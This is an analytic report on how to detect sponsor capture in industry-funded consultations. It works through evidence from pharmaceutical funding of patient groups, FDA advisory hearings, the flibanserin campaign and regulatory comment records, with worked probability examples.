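# Warning Signs of Sponsor Capture in Industry-Funded Public Consultation

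## What is sponsor capture, and what can a warning sign prove?

A public consultation is an organised process that asks members of the public, or groups speaking for them, for views meant to inform a decision. US federal agencies hold one whenever they publish a proposed rule and invite written comments. The body that advises England's National Health Service on which drugs to fund holds one when it hears patients describe life with a disease. Companies also hold consultations, as when a property developer meets the neighbours of a building site or a drug company gathers patients to discuss a trial. In recent years, the AI developers Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have paid for exercises in which ordinary people say how a chatbot should behave.

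A consultation's sponsor is a company that has a stake in the result and pays for the consultation or funds groups taking part in it. Sponsor capture occurs when the questions asked, the people heard, the record or the results shift toward the sponsor's interest and away from what participants would otherwise have said or obtained. A result that pleases the sponsor does not prove capture, because participants sometimes agree with the sponsor and may have wanted that result.

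Sponsorship creates a conflict of interest, which falls short of capture. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, written for medicine, defines such a conflict as circumstances in which a secondary interest, such as income, might unduly influence someone's judgment about a primary one, such as a patient's welfare. A moderator's primary interest is a fair hearing for everyone in the room, and the next contract from the company is a secondary one. The conflict exists even if the moderator's judgment is never affected, and the National Academies add that most secondary interests, including money, are legitimate within limits. A signed contract is enough to establish a conflict of interest, but establishing capture takes much more evidence because it is a claim about what happened afterwards.

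### A test borrowed from the study of regulators

Scholars first applied the word "capture" to government agencies that serve the industry they oversee at the public's expense. Engstrom (2013) pointed out that this definition depends on a prior idea of the public interest, so anyone alleging capture is comparing what happened with what would have happened if the agency had served that interest. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, thought that scholars and commentators had grown careless about this comparison. They defined capture as a process in which an industry, through its own intent and action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. In their view, anyone alleging it should show three things, which the table lists beside a version for consultations.

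| What Carpenter and Moss ask for | The equivalent in a consultation | Where evidence might lie |
|---|---|---|
| A model of the public interest that critics could prove wrong | An account of what participants would have said or obtained without the sponsor's hand in the process | An independent consultation on the same question; participants' votes and transcripts |
| A shift in policy away from the public interest and toward the industry | A gap, in the sponsor's favour, between that account and the actual questions, voices, record or results | Drafts of the questions; invitation lists; the final report read against the transcripts |
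| Action and intent by the industry that could plausibly have caused an appreciable part of the shift | Something the sponsor did that could plausibly have caused an appreciable part of the gap | Contracts, payment dates, emails |

The demands are strict because every regulation leaves somebody better off, so a looser test would always find capture. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, give the example of the US Federal Radio Commission, which in 1927 refused to widen the broadcast band. The usual explanation was that existing stations had quietly pressed the commission to keep out rivals. A closer look at the record turned up no evidence of improper pressure, and every major interest group, including listeners, had supported the decision. A strict test matters even more now that the term "capture" covers so much. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and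 colleagues, 2026) sorts the AI industry's methods alone into 27 mechanisms.

The consultation version leaves out intent, which Carpenter and Moss require. They accept that they will miss some cases because they think false diagnoses are the more common error. They apply the same standard to "cultural capture", in which regulators come to see the world as the industry does. But a sponsor usually hires the people who run its consultation, whereas an industry does not hire its regulator. A facilitator (the person or organisation hired to design, moderate or report on the process) may soften a report in the hope of more work, without the company asking for it or knowing about it. The participants' views are still lost. Outsiders can rarely establish motives anyway, as the National Academies note in explaining why conflict-of-interest policies do not try. The consultation version keeps the causal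 link because, without it, every result that suited a sponsor would count as capture.

Capture also varies in degree. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when special interests reduce the value of a regulation that still does more good than having none, and strong when the public would be better off without the regulation as it stands. Moss and Carpenter define capture as strong when B − K − C < η, where B is the benefits, K the costs, C the loss to capture and η the lowest acceptable net benefit. Similarly, a consultation that skips one awkward question may still be well worth holding, but one that merely lends legitimacy to a decision it cannot change, which critics call participation-washing, may be worse than none.

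### Where a sponsor can act

An airport that pays for a consultation with its neighbours about night flights will be involved in every stage, and most of what it does will be unobjectionable.

The airport begins by choosing the question. It limits the discussion to night flights because it schedules those and has no say over the motorway next door. Such a limit becomes a problem when it excludes something the sponsor would rather not discuss. The sponsor's power to decide which questions, options and background facts participants see is called agenda control. *Understanding pharmaceutical industry coalitions* (Tavares, Wakefield and colleagues, 2026) identifies a likely instance in the internal files of Mallinckrodt, a large opioid manufacturer. In 2014 the company founded a coalition with patient groups and professional bodies. Workshops at the first summit covered how to secure access to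 pain treatment and how to teach patients and prescribers responsible use. Tavares and colleagues argue that this choice of topics presented addiction as a matter of individual responsibility, unconnected to how companies had marketed the drugs.

Somebody then decides who will take part. The airport can properly give its recruiters a map of the flight path, since they need to find people who hear the planes, but it could not properly fill the places with its own staff. The drug company Janssen came close to doing that with a pain coalition it launched in 2011, which was meant to bring together company teams and outsiders from the "pain communities". Haddock, Elliott and colleagues (2025) found the membership list and reported in *Imagine the Possibilities Pain Coalition and Opioid Marketing to Veterans* that nine of the 19 original members were Janssen employees.

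The next warning signs concern who briefs the participants and who moderates. It is reasonable for the airport's noise engineer to explain the decibel map and take questions, because nobody else knows it as well. At Mallinckrodt's summit, a communications firm that worked for the company planned the event and facilitated the presentations. One speaker was a doctor who, according to a US Senate committee, had received substantial funding from opioid manufacturers. These facts don't show that the firm or the doctor misled anyone, but they are reasons to ask whether the participants also heard from someone with a different view.

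The airport may correct a wrong runway number in the draft report but should not rewrite the conclusions, and from outside the two can look alike. Members of Janssen's coalition published a paper on pain treatment in the military. Its acknowledgements credited a medical marketing firm, paid by Janssen, with "editorial support" and stated that the authors kept full control. Haddock and colleagues class the paper as ghostwriting. They point out that other papers by the firm had carried the same assurance, even though their authors had objected to claims that stayed in.

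Last, the sponsor decides what to adopt. The airport may reject a total ban on night landings because air ambulances need the runway, and if it gives that reason publicly, there is little to object to. Suspicion starts with selective uptake, where a sponsor adopts input that burdens it little and passes over more burdensome input. Industry saw the appeal of a harmless forum long ago. Carpenter and Moss quote an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president to leave the new federal railway commission alone. Olney wrote that the commission met the popular demand for supervision, while the supervision itself was "almost entirely nominal".

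### Did the money change anyone's mind?

Suppose a patient group takes a drug company's money and later urges a regulator to approve the company's drug. The company may have chosen the group because it already held that view. This would be a selection effect, in which sponsors fund or invite people who already agree with them. Or the money or attention may have changed what the group says, which would be an influence effect. The public record is the same in both cases, and this is the main difficulty in interpreting any sign of capture.

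Selection by disease is easy to document. Gentilini and Parvanova (2023), in *Industry funding of patient organisations in the UK*, traced £22.6 million that drug companies paid to British patient groups in 2020. About 90% of it went to groups whose diseases matched the paying company's own products or research. This does not show that companies chose groups for their opinions. A firm that makes epilepsy drugs will naturally know the epilepsy charities, whether or not they agree with it about prices or side effects.

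The dates of payments can help distinguish a sponsor's influence from existing agreement. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021), in *Hall of Mirrors*, studied comments on proposed US regulations by companies and by the nonprofits that those companies' foundations fund. They distinguish "comments-for-sale", where a grant changes what the nonprofit writes, from "comments facilitation", where it lets a like-minded nonprofit afford to write. To separate the two, they compared each pair of company and nonprofit with itself over time, so that any standing agreement between them would cancel out. The pair's comments were most alike in the year immediately after a donation, which stable agreement cannot explain. Very precise selection might explain it, if a company gives money just when a nonprofit shares its view on the rule under discussion. Bertrand and colleagues concede this possibility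 but question how plausible such precision is. Some evidence supports the possibility, though. Hennessy, Fahey and Larkin (2024), in *Commercial influences on patient and public involvement*, cite evidence that drug companies fund patient groups more readily when a new product is coming up for review.

If charities for the same disease, with similar members, take different positions depending on who funds them, the difference cannot be due to sponsors choosing which diseases to support. It could still be due to sponsors choosing charities that already agreed with them, so the most useful comparison would be with groups that lost or missed out on funding for reasons unrelated to their views, for example because a merger closed the grant programme.

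Internal documents can show intent directly. In a leaked email about groups that would defend its weedkiller Roundup, a Monsanto executive wrote that the key was "keeping Monsanto in the background". But few companies' files become public, and most of those that do come from lawsuits, so they are a poor sample of sponsors in general. Written plans may also never be carried out, as Tavares and colleagues warn about their own archive. Olney's letter has the same weakness. It records what one lawyer with a stake in the matter predicted the railway commission would do, but scholars later cited it as evidence of what the commission did.

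Even pure selection can distort a consultation. Suppose 20 local groups have a view on a sponsor's plan, ten for it and ten against, but only four on each side can afford to attend. If the sponsor pays for the other six supporters to come, the room holds ten groups in favour and four against, although no group has changed its mind. In *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, Holman and Bruner (2017) make the same point about science, where industry funding can bias a whole research community without corrupting any one researcher. Bertrand and colleagues argue that a regulator who does not know who paid will misread the turnout, and their model suggests that disclosure can reduce the damage under some conditions. The remedy also depends on whether the problem is influence or selection, because protecting a group from influence requires income that does not depend on the sponsor, while correcting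 for selection requires the organisers to pay for the other side to attend too.

### What a warning sign adds

Daniel Carpenter complained in ProMarket that there are no agreed measurements or red flags for identifying regulatory capture. There are none for consultations either. Here, a warning sign means an observable feature that is more common in captured processes than in uncaptured ones. It raises suspicion but does not prove capture. An example with invented numbers shows how to calculate how much suspicion a sign should raise.

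Suppose that 300 of 1,000 sponsored consultations are captured, so the prior chance of capture is 30%. Suppose also that a warning sign, such as a report that omits the participants' votes, appears in 80% of the captured consultations and 40% of the uncaptured ones. The sign then appears in 240 captured consultations and 280 uncaptured ones, so the chance that a consultation with the sign is captured is 240/520, or about 46%. The sign raises the chance of capture from 30% to 46%, but the consultation is still more likely to be uncaptured.

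A second sign with the same frequencies, independent of the first, would appear in 80% of the 240 captured cases and 40% of the 280 uncaptured ones. That leaves 192 captured and 112 uncaptured cases with both signs, so the chance of capture is now 192/304, or about 63%.

These results depend on the ratio between the two frequencies. A feature found in 80% of captured processes and 75% of uncaptured ones would raise the chance only from 30% to 31%, however suspicious it looked. Sponsorship itself would not change the chance at all, because every sponsored consultation has a sponsor. The results also depend on the starting figure, which nobody knows for real consultations. If only 10% were captured, one sign would raise the chance to 18% and two independent signs would raise it to 31%.

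Accusations of capture are weak evidence that it occurred. Yackee (2022), in *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, asked interest groups involved in 41 US Food and Drug Administration rules and guidance documents whether the industry had captured the process, using the same definition for all of them. Groups that had failed to get what they wanted were more likely to say yes. Most decisions disappoint someone, so complaints from the losing side will also be common in processes that haven't been captured. A complaint from a participant who got the desired result ought to count for more.

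The rise from 46% to 63% depended on the two signs being independent, but real signs often share a cause. For example, a small budget can produce both a rushed meeting and the lack of an outside evaluator, in honest consultations as well as captured ones. An uncaptured process that shows one of these signs is then much more likely than usual to show the other. Suppose each sign still appears in 80% of captured processes and 40% of uncaptured ones, but among processes with a rushed meeting, 90% of the captured and 70% of the uncaptured also lack an evaluator. That leaves 216 captured cases and 196 uncaptured ones with both signs, so the chance of capture rises only to 52%. If the two signs always appeared together, the chance would stay at 46%.

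Capture produces all of the warning signs, which is why they are informative, so some connection between them is harmless. The problem is that a small budget, a tight deadline or an inexperienced facilitator can also produce several signs at once in honest consultations. Five signs from one hurried report may therefore be little more evidence than one. A payment made shortly before a group changed its position, together with a final report that departs from the transcripts, would be harder to explain by a single innocent cause.

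## Do industry-funded patient groups and speakers take their funders' side?

Drug companies give money to patient groups, the non-profit organisations that represent people with a disease or users of health services. Many of these groups advise public bodies on the companies' products by commenting on draft guidelines, testifying at hearings on new drugs and telling health services which treatments to pay for. Agencies publish much of this advice, and some countries' industry codes require companies to list their payments, so researchers can compare a group's opinions with its income. They look for agreement with the funder as a warning sign, but agreement alone means little because patients often want the drug a company is selling. A better measure is whether groups with company money take the companies' side more often than groups without it when both answer the same question.

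### How common the money is

Fabbri, Parker and colleagues (2020), in *Industry funding of patient and health consumer organisations*, screened 5,309 references and kept 26 studies of drug and device companies' funding of patient groups, nearly all from rich countries. All 26 were cross-sectional, observing groups at only one point in time, so none could show whether funding changes a group's positions or companies fund groups that already agree with them.

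Fifteen of the studies estimated how many groups take industry money, with results from 20% (12 of 61 groups) to 83% (86 of 104 large US groups). The reviewers did not average these estimates because they varied too widely, for reasons the reviewers could not identify. Some groups received a few per cent of their budget from companies and others nearly all of it. Of the 104 large US groups, 37 had at least one drug, device or biotechnology executive on the board. In four studies dating from 2008 to 2012, only 27% of the groups that took industry money (175 of 642) disclosed it on their websites, though practice may have changed since.

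### Four disputes

Only four of the 26 studies examined whether funding was associated with particular positions. Fabbri and colleagues rated the evidence on positions "very low" on GRADE, a scale medical reviewers use to rate their confidence in a result. Observational studies usually start at "low", and reviewers lower the rating for faults such as small samples. "Very low" means that reviewers have very little confidence in the estimate and expect the truth to differ substantially from it. The rating is based on two studies, one of them low quality, which covered 37 groups in total. It reflects weak evidence and doesn't imply that funded groups are independent.

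The larger of the two concerned opioid painkillers. In response to rising addiction and overdose deaths, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) drafted a guideline on prescribing them for chronic pain and invited comments. Dora Lin and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University looked up who funded the organisations that replied. Among the patient groups, 15 of the 17 without industry money supported the recommendations, compared with four of the nine that took money from opioid manufacturers. If funding and opinion were unrelated, a gap that wide, in that direction, would arise by chance about 3% of the time. But the result depends on very few groups. If two more of the funded groups had supported the guideline, the figure would be about 20%.

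Lin's full sample also included professional bodies. About 80% of all the organisations backed the draft, according to Pacific Standard's *Why Some Doctors' Groups Blocked Opioid Reform*. So did 62% of those with opioid money. Funded organisations can mostly support a guideline and still oppose it more often than others do, so Pain News Network's *Bias and Conflict of Interest in Opioid Guidelines Study* was wrong to treat the 62% figure as disproof of the researchers' theory. The article's other complaints are stronger. The researchers counted any payment, however small, as a conflict, so one of them, Caleb Alexander, had a conflict too because he had taken a $668 consulting fee. He and a co-author had also written to the CDC in support of the guideline. Alexander conceded that the study "was not designed for causal inference". The link between funding and opposition also has another possible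 explanation, since opioid makers would naturally fund groups for people in pain, and those people had their own reasons to fear limits on prescribing.

The smaller study surveyed groups that had official relations with the European Medicines Agency about a proposal to let drug companies give more information to patients. Critics saw parts of the proposal as disguised advertising. All six industry-funded groups supported a larger role for industry and none of the five others did, a split that would occur by chance alone once in 462 times. But the same groups hardly differed on two related questions. One of the six funded groups and one of the five others supported broadcast advertising of drugs, and two of the funded groups and one of the others would have allowed brand names in disease-awareness advertising. If company money produced a general loyalty to industry, the funded groups should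 have been clearly more supportive on these questions too.

A third study examined a US plan to cut spending on Part B drugs in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, partly by reducing doctors' financial incentive to prescribe the more expensive ones. Of the 147 patient groups that opposed the plan, 110 (75%) had received industry funding. This figure is hard to interpret because nobody checked the funding of groups that supported the plan or stayed silent. If 83% of large US groups take industry money, a random selection of groups could easily include a similar share.

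Public Citizen, a consumer organisation that campaigns for lower drug prices, has since produced another count of this kind. *Patient Groups, Big Pharma & Medicare Price Negotiation* (Knievel and Claypool, 2026) checked the 74 organisations that signed a letter supporting the EPIC Act, a bill that would delay Medicare's price negotiations for some drugs. At least 54 had financial or partnership ties to drug companies. The count is probably too low, since US non-profits don't have to name their corporate donors, but it has no comparison group either. Some groups may also have their own reasons to resist price reforms. In a KFF Health News report on a similar dispute, the legal scholar Rachel Sachs said that an insurer may stop covering a drug if it cannot agree on a price with the drug company.

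In the remaining study, researchers read 16 consumer groups' web pages on breast screening and counted how many of 17 items about possible harms each group mentioned. Groups with industry funding mentioned 3.7 on average, and the others mentioned 10. With so few groups, the difference was not statistically significant, but readers can use the same method to check what a group leaves out even when it has taken no formal position.

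### Who speaks at the FDA's hearings

Before deciding on a new drug, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often convenes a committee of outside experts, and most of these meetings include time for the public to speak. Leah Rand and colleagues studied the records of 161 such meetings, held from 2015 to 2023, and published their findings in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. Their institution, Mass General Brigham, reported the main figures in an announcement, *Those with Positive Experiences or Conflicts of Interest Dominate FDA Drug Advisory Meetings*. The researchers counted 1,481 testimonies by 1,217 people, with patients and their relatives giving 48% of the testimonies and clinicians 21%. Overall, 82% of speakers supported approval and 43% disclosed a conflict of interest, typically money from a drug company to themselves or their organisation. Speakers who disclosed a conflict were 11% more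 likely to support the drug than those who reported none.

The gap is small. If the 11% is a simple ratio, it implies support of about 87% among speakers with a conflict and 78% among the rest. Hearing a speaker praise a drug would then, on that evidence alone, raise the estimated chance that the speaker has a conflict only from 43% to 46%.

Earlier research found a stronger link. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, by Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, reviewed 18 studies covering 1997 to 2022. Speakers with financial conflicts were consistently more likely to praise the drug, with odds ratios from 3.0 to 6.1. When most speakers already support a drug, an odds ratio looks larger than the change in percentages. If 78% of speakers without a conflict support a drug, the odds of support are 78 to 22, or about 3.5. Tripling those odds gives 91%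 support, and multiplying them by 6.1 gives 96%. The rise from 78% to 87% in Rand's result is an odds ratio of a little under two, which is still weaker than the earlier results.

Part of the reason may be what the study counted as a conflict. Rand told the Harvard Gazette, in *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug-approval hearings?*, that 44% of patients and relatives disclosed one, mostly for travel. Few patients can afford to reach the FDA's headquarters in Maryland on a weekday, so the drug's maker flies them there. Rand's team did not rank conflicts by size, so a plane ticket counted the same as a consulting contract. Rand also thought the study had probably missed some conflicts and that a full count would show a stronger link.

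The influence of funding can be hard to separate from that of illness. In *Financial conflicts of interest during meetings* (2022), a study of the FDA's heart and kidney drug meetings, speakers with a financial conflict were more likely to testify in a drug's favour, but so were speakers who had the disease. The odds ratio for having the disease was 13, with a confidence interval from about 3 to 60. Patients who have few treatments will often want another one, whether or not they receive industry funding.

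Among patients and relatives with experience of the drug under review, often through a clinical trial, 99% supported approval. Public health advocates, who came from bodies such as Public Citizen that are not devoted to a single disease, gave 13% of the testimonies. They were the only type of speaker that mostly did not support approval (72% of their testimonies).

It's very unlikely that 99% of the people who take a new drug are glad they did. Rand asked whether the FDA was failing to hear from those with bad experiences, such as patients who felt that a small chance of benefit didn't justify the side effects. Suppose, as an invented example, that 300 people took a drug in trials, and 100 were pleased with it and 200 were not. If one in ten of the pleased patients testifies and one in 200 of the others does, the committee hears ten supporters and one critic, although two thirds of the patients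 were disappointed. This can happen without anyone lying or changing their mind. The company's travel money goes to people who want to speak for the drug, while disappointed patients may have left the trial and moved on.

A committee then cannot tell from the record whether most patients like the drug or whether only those who like it came. The trial data that committees see can help, because they include patients who dropped out or reported side effects. This is one reason to doubt that one-sided testimony decides many cases. The FDA's action matched the committee's advice after 262 of 298 meetings between 2010 and 2021, but Rand said the team could not connect what speakers said with how committees voted. Most other consultations have nothing like trial data to check testimony against, so missing critics are harder to notice.

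### The campaign for flibanserin

Flibanserin, sold as Addyi, is a pill for low sexual desire in women. The FDA rejected it twice before approving it in August 2015, against the recommendations of its own reviewers. On average it added about half a "sexually satisfying event" a month. It carries the agency's most serious warning because it can cause dizziness and, when mixed with alcohol, unconsciousness.

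Reporters for Type Investigations traced how women's organisations came to campaign for flibanserin. In 2013 Audrey Sheppard, a former head of the FDA's Office of Women's Health, was a consultant for the drug's maker, Sprout Pharmaceuticals, and began introducing feminist and medical leaders to the drug. The first meetings were about new data, which several of the leaders found unconvincing. By early 2014 Sheppard and Sprout's chief executive were arguing instead that the FDA was biased against women, because it had approved several sex drugs for men. A campaign called Even the Score then took up that argument with parodies of Viagra advertisements and a petition, and 11 members of Congress wrote to the FDA in support.

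In October 2014 the FDA held a meeting to hear from patients with low sexual desire. The panels were full of women in matching teal scarves, some of whom acknowledged that Sprout and Even the Score had paid for them to attend. At the committee hearing the following year, women Sprout had flown in sat among representatives of Even the Score's member organisations, and the crowd hissed at experts who raised the risks of Sprout's drug.

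The strongest evidence of capture in this case comes from the campaign's own members. Board members of Black Women's Health Imperative, Jewish Women International and the American College of Nurse Midwives said they were surprised to find their organisations backing a drug. Some believed they had joined a campaign for equity in sexual health. One said it looked as though the groups "were tricked", and the midwives later withdrew. The drug's critics also complained, but the members' complaints are stronger evidence because their side had won, and losers often allege capture.

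The philosopher Bennett Holman and Sally Geislar discuss the case in *Sex Drugs and Corporate Ventriloquism* (2022). Corporate ventriloquism means that a company speaks through people who appear to be independent of it. Other scholars had already applied the term to the coal industry. According to Hennessy and colleagues' summary of the study, patients with industry ties described low desire in biological terms and reported success with drugs, while patients without such ties testified differently. This difference is a more informative sign of capture than support for approval, because it concerns how speakers explain their condition as well as what they want the FDA to do.

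Some philosophers have proposed that citizens with a stake in the outcome should take part in research, partly as a check on industry money. Holman and Geislar's main argument, based on the case of flibanserin, is that a company can turn such a programme to its own use. Holman describes the contest between reformers and companies as an asymmetric arms race, in which reformers close one route of influence and companies, with more money and a strong incentive, look for another. Patient hearings, for example, gave the public a voice at the FDA but also made sympathetic patients more valuable to drug companies. Anyone proposing a safeguard should therefore ask how a well-funded company would respond to it.

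Diana Zuckerman, a health researcher who opposed approval, believes that other companies copied the method. She pointed to a hearing where about a thousand parents pressed for approval of a muscular dystrophy drug that had been tested on 12 patients. But parents of children with a devastating disease hardly need a company's encouragement to do that. Likewise, some women with low desire surely wanted flibanserin. What happened after the campaign won is more telling. According to The Hastings Center's *The Score is Even*, the campaign's website had promised to keep working for equity in sexual health, but the last thing posted there was a victory video the day after approval, and the site eventually disappeared. A single-issue campaign may reasonably close once it has won, but this one had claimed a wider purpose.

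### When everyone agrees with the company

The main evidence against this warning sign comes from Canada. A national agency advises most of the country's public drug plans on which drugs to pay for, and it considers a patient group's submission only if the group declares its conflicts of interest. Lexchin (2019), in *Association between commercial funding of Canadian patient groups and their views*, collected these submissions. Two readers, who did not know which groups had conflicts, judged whether each submission was favourable, neutral or unfavourable to the drug. Lexchin analysed submissions about cheaper copies of biological drugs (drugs made from living cells) separately.

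| Submission about | Companies funding the group | Favourable | Neutral | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any other drug | The drug's maker | 191 | 23 | 2 |
| Any other drug | Other companies only | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| Any other drug | None | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| A cheaper copy | The original's maker, alone or with the copy's maker | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| A cheaper copy | The copy's maker only, or neither | 2 | 0 | 0 |

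For drugs that were not copies of existing ones, 88% of submissions from groups with money from the drug's maker were favourable, compared with 96% of the 23 submissions from groups with no company money. This is the opposite of what we would expect if money bought support, but the difference is small enough to be chance. Company money could hardly have raised support further, because nearly every group without it was already in favour. Groups with a low opinion of a drug may also not make a submission.

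The question being asked probably explains much of the agreement, because patients and the company both gain if the public plan pays for a drug, while taxpayers bear the cost. Fabbri and colleagues noted that their four studies all dealt with disputes in which the sponsor's interest conflicted with that of patients or the public. The opioid and European results suggest that funded and unfunded groups can differ sharply in such disputes. The Canadian figures show that an observer can learn very little from the sign when patients and the company want the same thing.

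The cheaper copies are an exception. The company that sells the original stands to lose from them, and only five of the 20 submissions were favourable. All five unfavourable submissions came from groups that took money from the original's maker, but so did 18 of the 20 overall, which leaves only two for comparison. Lexchin saw no clear pattern in such small numbers. Patients who are doing well on the original may also have their own reasons to distrust a substitute.

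Patient groups have also acted directly against drug companies' interests. Fabbri and colleagues point out that HIV groups helped force down the price of HIV drugs by taking positions the manufacturers did not share. This example counts against the warning sign only to the extent that those groups were also taking the manufacturers' money. By contrast, the HIV+Hepatitis Policy Institute, whose funders include the HIV drug makers Gilead and ViiV, signed the 2026 letter supporting the EPIC Act. It is only one organisation, and it may sincerely believe that the negotiations would harm its members.

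Interviews suggest that funders sometimes try to influence patient groups, and that some of these attempts work. For *'Lines in the sand'*, Parker, Grundy and colleagues interviewed 27 staff and board members from 23 Australian patient groups. One recalled a company representative trying to stop a story in a group's publication, and another described a company trying to control the content of an educational seminar. A third said the group had produced an information pack because a funder asked for it, although it was not the best use of staff time. Interviewees also described rules they had made to protect themselves, such as limits on funders setting the agenda. As Parker and colleagues acknowledge, interviewees had an interest in presenting their groups as independent, so their admissions of pressure are more credible than their accounts of resisting it.

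Even if patient groups would often support a drug anyway, companies seem to fund them when that support is useful. In Australia, drug companies gave A$34.5 million to 230 patient organisations between 2013 and 2016, the limbic reported. The main funders of the five groups that received the most made drugs for those groups' conditions that the government was then considering for subsidy, according to the review *Financial relationships between patient and consumer representatives and the health industry*. In Britain, Gentilini and Parvanova found a match between companies' drugs, including those still in development, and the groups they funded. Groups for rare diseases, which affect less than 5% of the population, received over 20% of the money and relied on fewer companies.

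This evidence does not show that payments changed anyone's opinion, but funding only groups that already agree with the sponsor would still skew the submissions an agency receives. A grant made shortly before a review is a reason to ask which groups could not afford to take part, even if the funded group has always held the same view.

Studies of industry-funded patient groups have examined the funding much more than its effects. *Patient organizations involvement in healthcare* (Gentilini, Parvanova and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 61 articles from 2000 to 2024. Thirty dealt with conflicts of interest in groups' relations with industry, but the review classified only one, Lexchin's study, as research on industry's influence over groups' part in decisions about which drugs to pay for.

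### What disclosure can repair

Disclosure rules seem to make a large difference to what the public learns. Healio's *Comments on proposed CDC guidelines lack transparency for conflicts of interest* (2017) reported that the CDC did not ask organisations to disclose their conflicts when it consulted on its opioid guideline. None of the nine patient groups with opioid money mentioned it. At FDA meetings on cancer drugs, 20 of 22 speakers with industry funding (91%) disclosed it. Fabbri and colleagues attribute the difference to the two agencies' policies. According to Rand, the FDA only encourages speakers to disclose, so a clear request may work well even without a requirement.

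The 91% is probably too high for FDA hearings in general. MDedge reported that researchers checked 112 speakers at the agency's pain-drug meetings and found that about 20% disclosed a conflict. Another 5% had an undisclosed financial tie to the drug's sponsor that predated the meeting, and 13% had an undisclosed tie of uncertain date. If these categories don't overlap, between about half and four fifths of the speakers with ties disclosed them.

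Canada makes disclosure a condition of taking part, but the information is still poor. Lexchin (2025), in *Information About Canadian Patient Groups' Conflicts of Interest and Industry Funding*, compared groups' declarations to the drug agency with their websites and with the companies' own lists, and found all three sources incomplete and inconsistent. Lexchin also cites a British study in which companies reported about three and a half times as many payments as the recipient groups did. Lexchin, Batt and colleagues, in *National patient groups in Canada and their disclosure of relationships*, found that 53 of 97 groups reported donations from drug companies on their websites, but only one gave the total.

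A disclosure that a patient group receives industry funding does not show how much the group depends on that money unless it includes amounts. Myeloma Canada told the agency that companies supplied 36% of its budget, while Cystic Fibrosis Canada put the share at 2% or less. A disclosure without amounts also does little to distinguish groups when most of them could make it. In the later Canadian sample, 156 of 180 submissions came from groups with a conflict on record.

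Public disclosure can also miss drug-company funding of the organisations that representatives work with. By law, FDA drug committees include a consumer representative, and the agency usually appoints a patient representative as well. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, examined these representatives' roles in advocacy organisations for 234 meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38% of the meetings, at least one representative was active in an organisation with drug-company funding, and at 11% the money came from the maker of the drug under review. Often nobody disclosed the tie at the meeting. Even when a representative names the organisation, the audience does not learn who funds it, and the public has no official way to find out. The FDA's disclosure form covers such ties only in a section headed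 "Other Involvements", which takes up about 2% of the form. The representatives may have told the FDA about the ties privately, and Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether the ties affected any vote.

Disclosure helps outsiders analyze the support a sponsor receives. An agency that knows the funders can see that five supportive letters came from groups with the same sponsor. Researchers can compare funded with unfunded groups, which Lin's team could do only after searching tax records and annual reports. Disclosure does less for the people inside a campaign. The Even the Score campaign listed Sprout as a sponsor on its website, below the logos of its non-profit members, but some of those members' boards still did not know what they had joined.

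Disclosure also does not change who speaks. Even if every speaker at a hearing declares a free flight, almost none of them will be patients who regret taking the drug. The study of heart and kidney meetings suggested choosing speakers at random as well as requiring disclosure. Random selection from volunteers would still favour enthusiasts, so speakers would have to be drawn from everyone who took the drug in trials, including those who dropped out. Companies usually run the trials, so the FDA would probably need their help to reach those patients.

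## What do regulatory comment records reveal about hidden sponsors?

US federal agencies make most regulations through notice-and-comment rulemaking. An agency publishes a draft rule, usually gives the public 30 to 60 days to send written comments, and then has to explain the final rule and how it dealt with the comments. Commenters can sue if the agency neglects their arguments, so it has good reason to keep a careful file, and most of that file ends up on a public website, Regulations.gov. A company that convenes a private panel may publish only a summary of the advice, or nothing, but the regulatory file lets researchers compare thousands of comments with one another and with the final rule.

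Regulatory comment records do not show who funds the commenters, and this is hard to find out, particularly when the money is a charitable grant. Some researchers think citizens and civil servants have almost no chance of detecting such grants without detailed data, according to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school.

### Tracing grants through tax returns

Bertrand and colleagues traced corporate donations through tax returns. American corporate foundations must list every grant above $5,000 on a public form. The team found foundations for 532 of 1,397 large companies and matched each grant recipient's name, city and state to a national list of nonprofits. They then collected comments posted on Regulations.gov from 2003 to 2016, used software to pick out 981,232 that organisations appeared to have written, and matched the commenters to the companies and nonprofits. Gifts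 that companies make directly rather than through a foundation do not appear on these forms, so the study misses the payments that are easiest to hide.

The researchers first tested whether a company and a nonprofit commented on the same rule more often after the company gave the nonprofit a grant. In an average year, 0.175% of all possible pairs commented on the same rule. The rate was about 1.2 percentage points higher among pairs where the company had given the nonprofit money that year or the year before. Most of this gap has an innocent explanation, since a drug company and a hospital charity, for example, would both comment on health rules without a grant. When the researchers compared each pair with itself in other years, the gap shrank to 0.133 points, about a ninth of its original size.

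They describe this remainder as a 76% increase, which is correct relative to the average pair. But funded pairs already commented together far more often than average, so most of their joint comments would probably have happened without the latest grant. The method may also miss some influence. If a company gives to the same nonprofit every year, there is no year without a grant for comparison, and any lasting effect of the money looks like long-standing agreement.

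The remainder is small, but it is better evidence than the large gap because any standing agreement between a company and a nonprofit cancels out of it. The timing also counts against two other explanations, that the relationship slowly strengthened or that companies rewarded nonprofits for past support. In either case, grants made the year after a comment should also be associated with joint commenting. In the strictest version of the test they were not, while grants made beforehand were. The data give only the year of each comment, so they can't show whether a grant came before or after a comment in the same year, but the link came mainly from grants made the previous year. Companies may still time their grants to reach nonprofits that already agree with them.

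### What the nonprofits wrote, and how agencies replied

To test whether a grant changes the content of comments, Bertrand and colleagues merged everything an organisation had sent about one rule in one year into a single document. They counted the words in each document, giving more weight to words that appear in few documents. They then used latent semantic analysis to turn each document's counts into a vector, a list of numbers that places documents about similar things close together even when their wording differs. The similarity of two comments with vectors a and b is the cosine of the angle between them, (a · b) / (|a| |b|), which equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. In some tests they first subtracted each organisation's average vector, so that a habit such as heavy legal jargon would not count as agreement.

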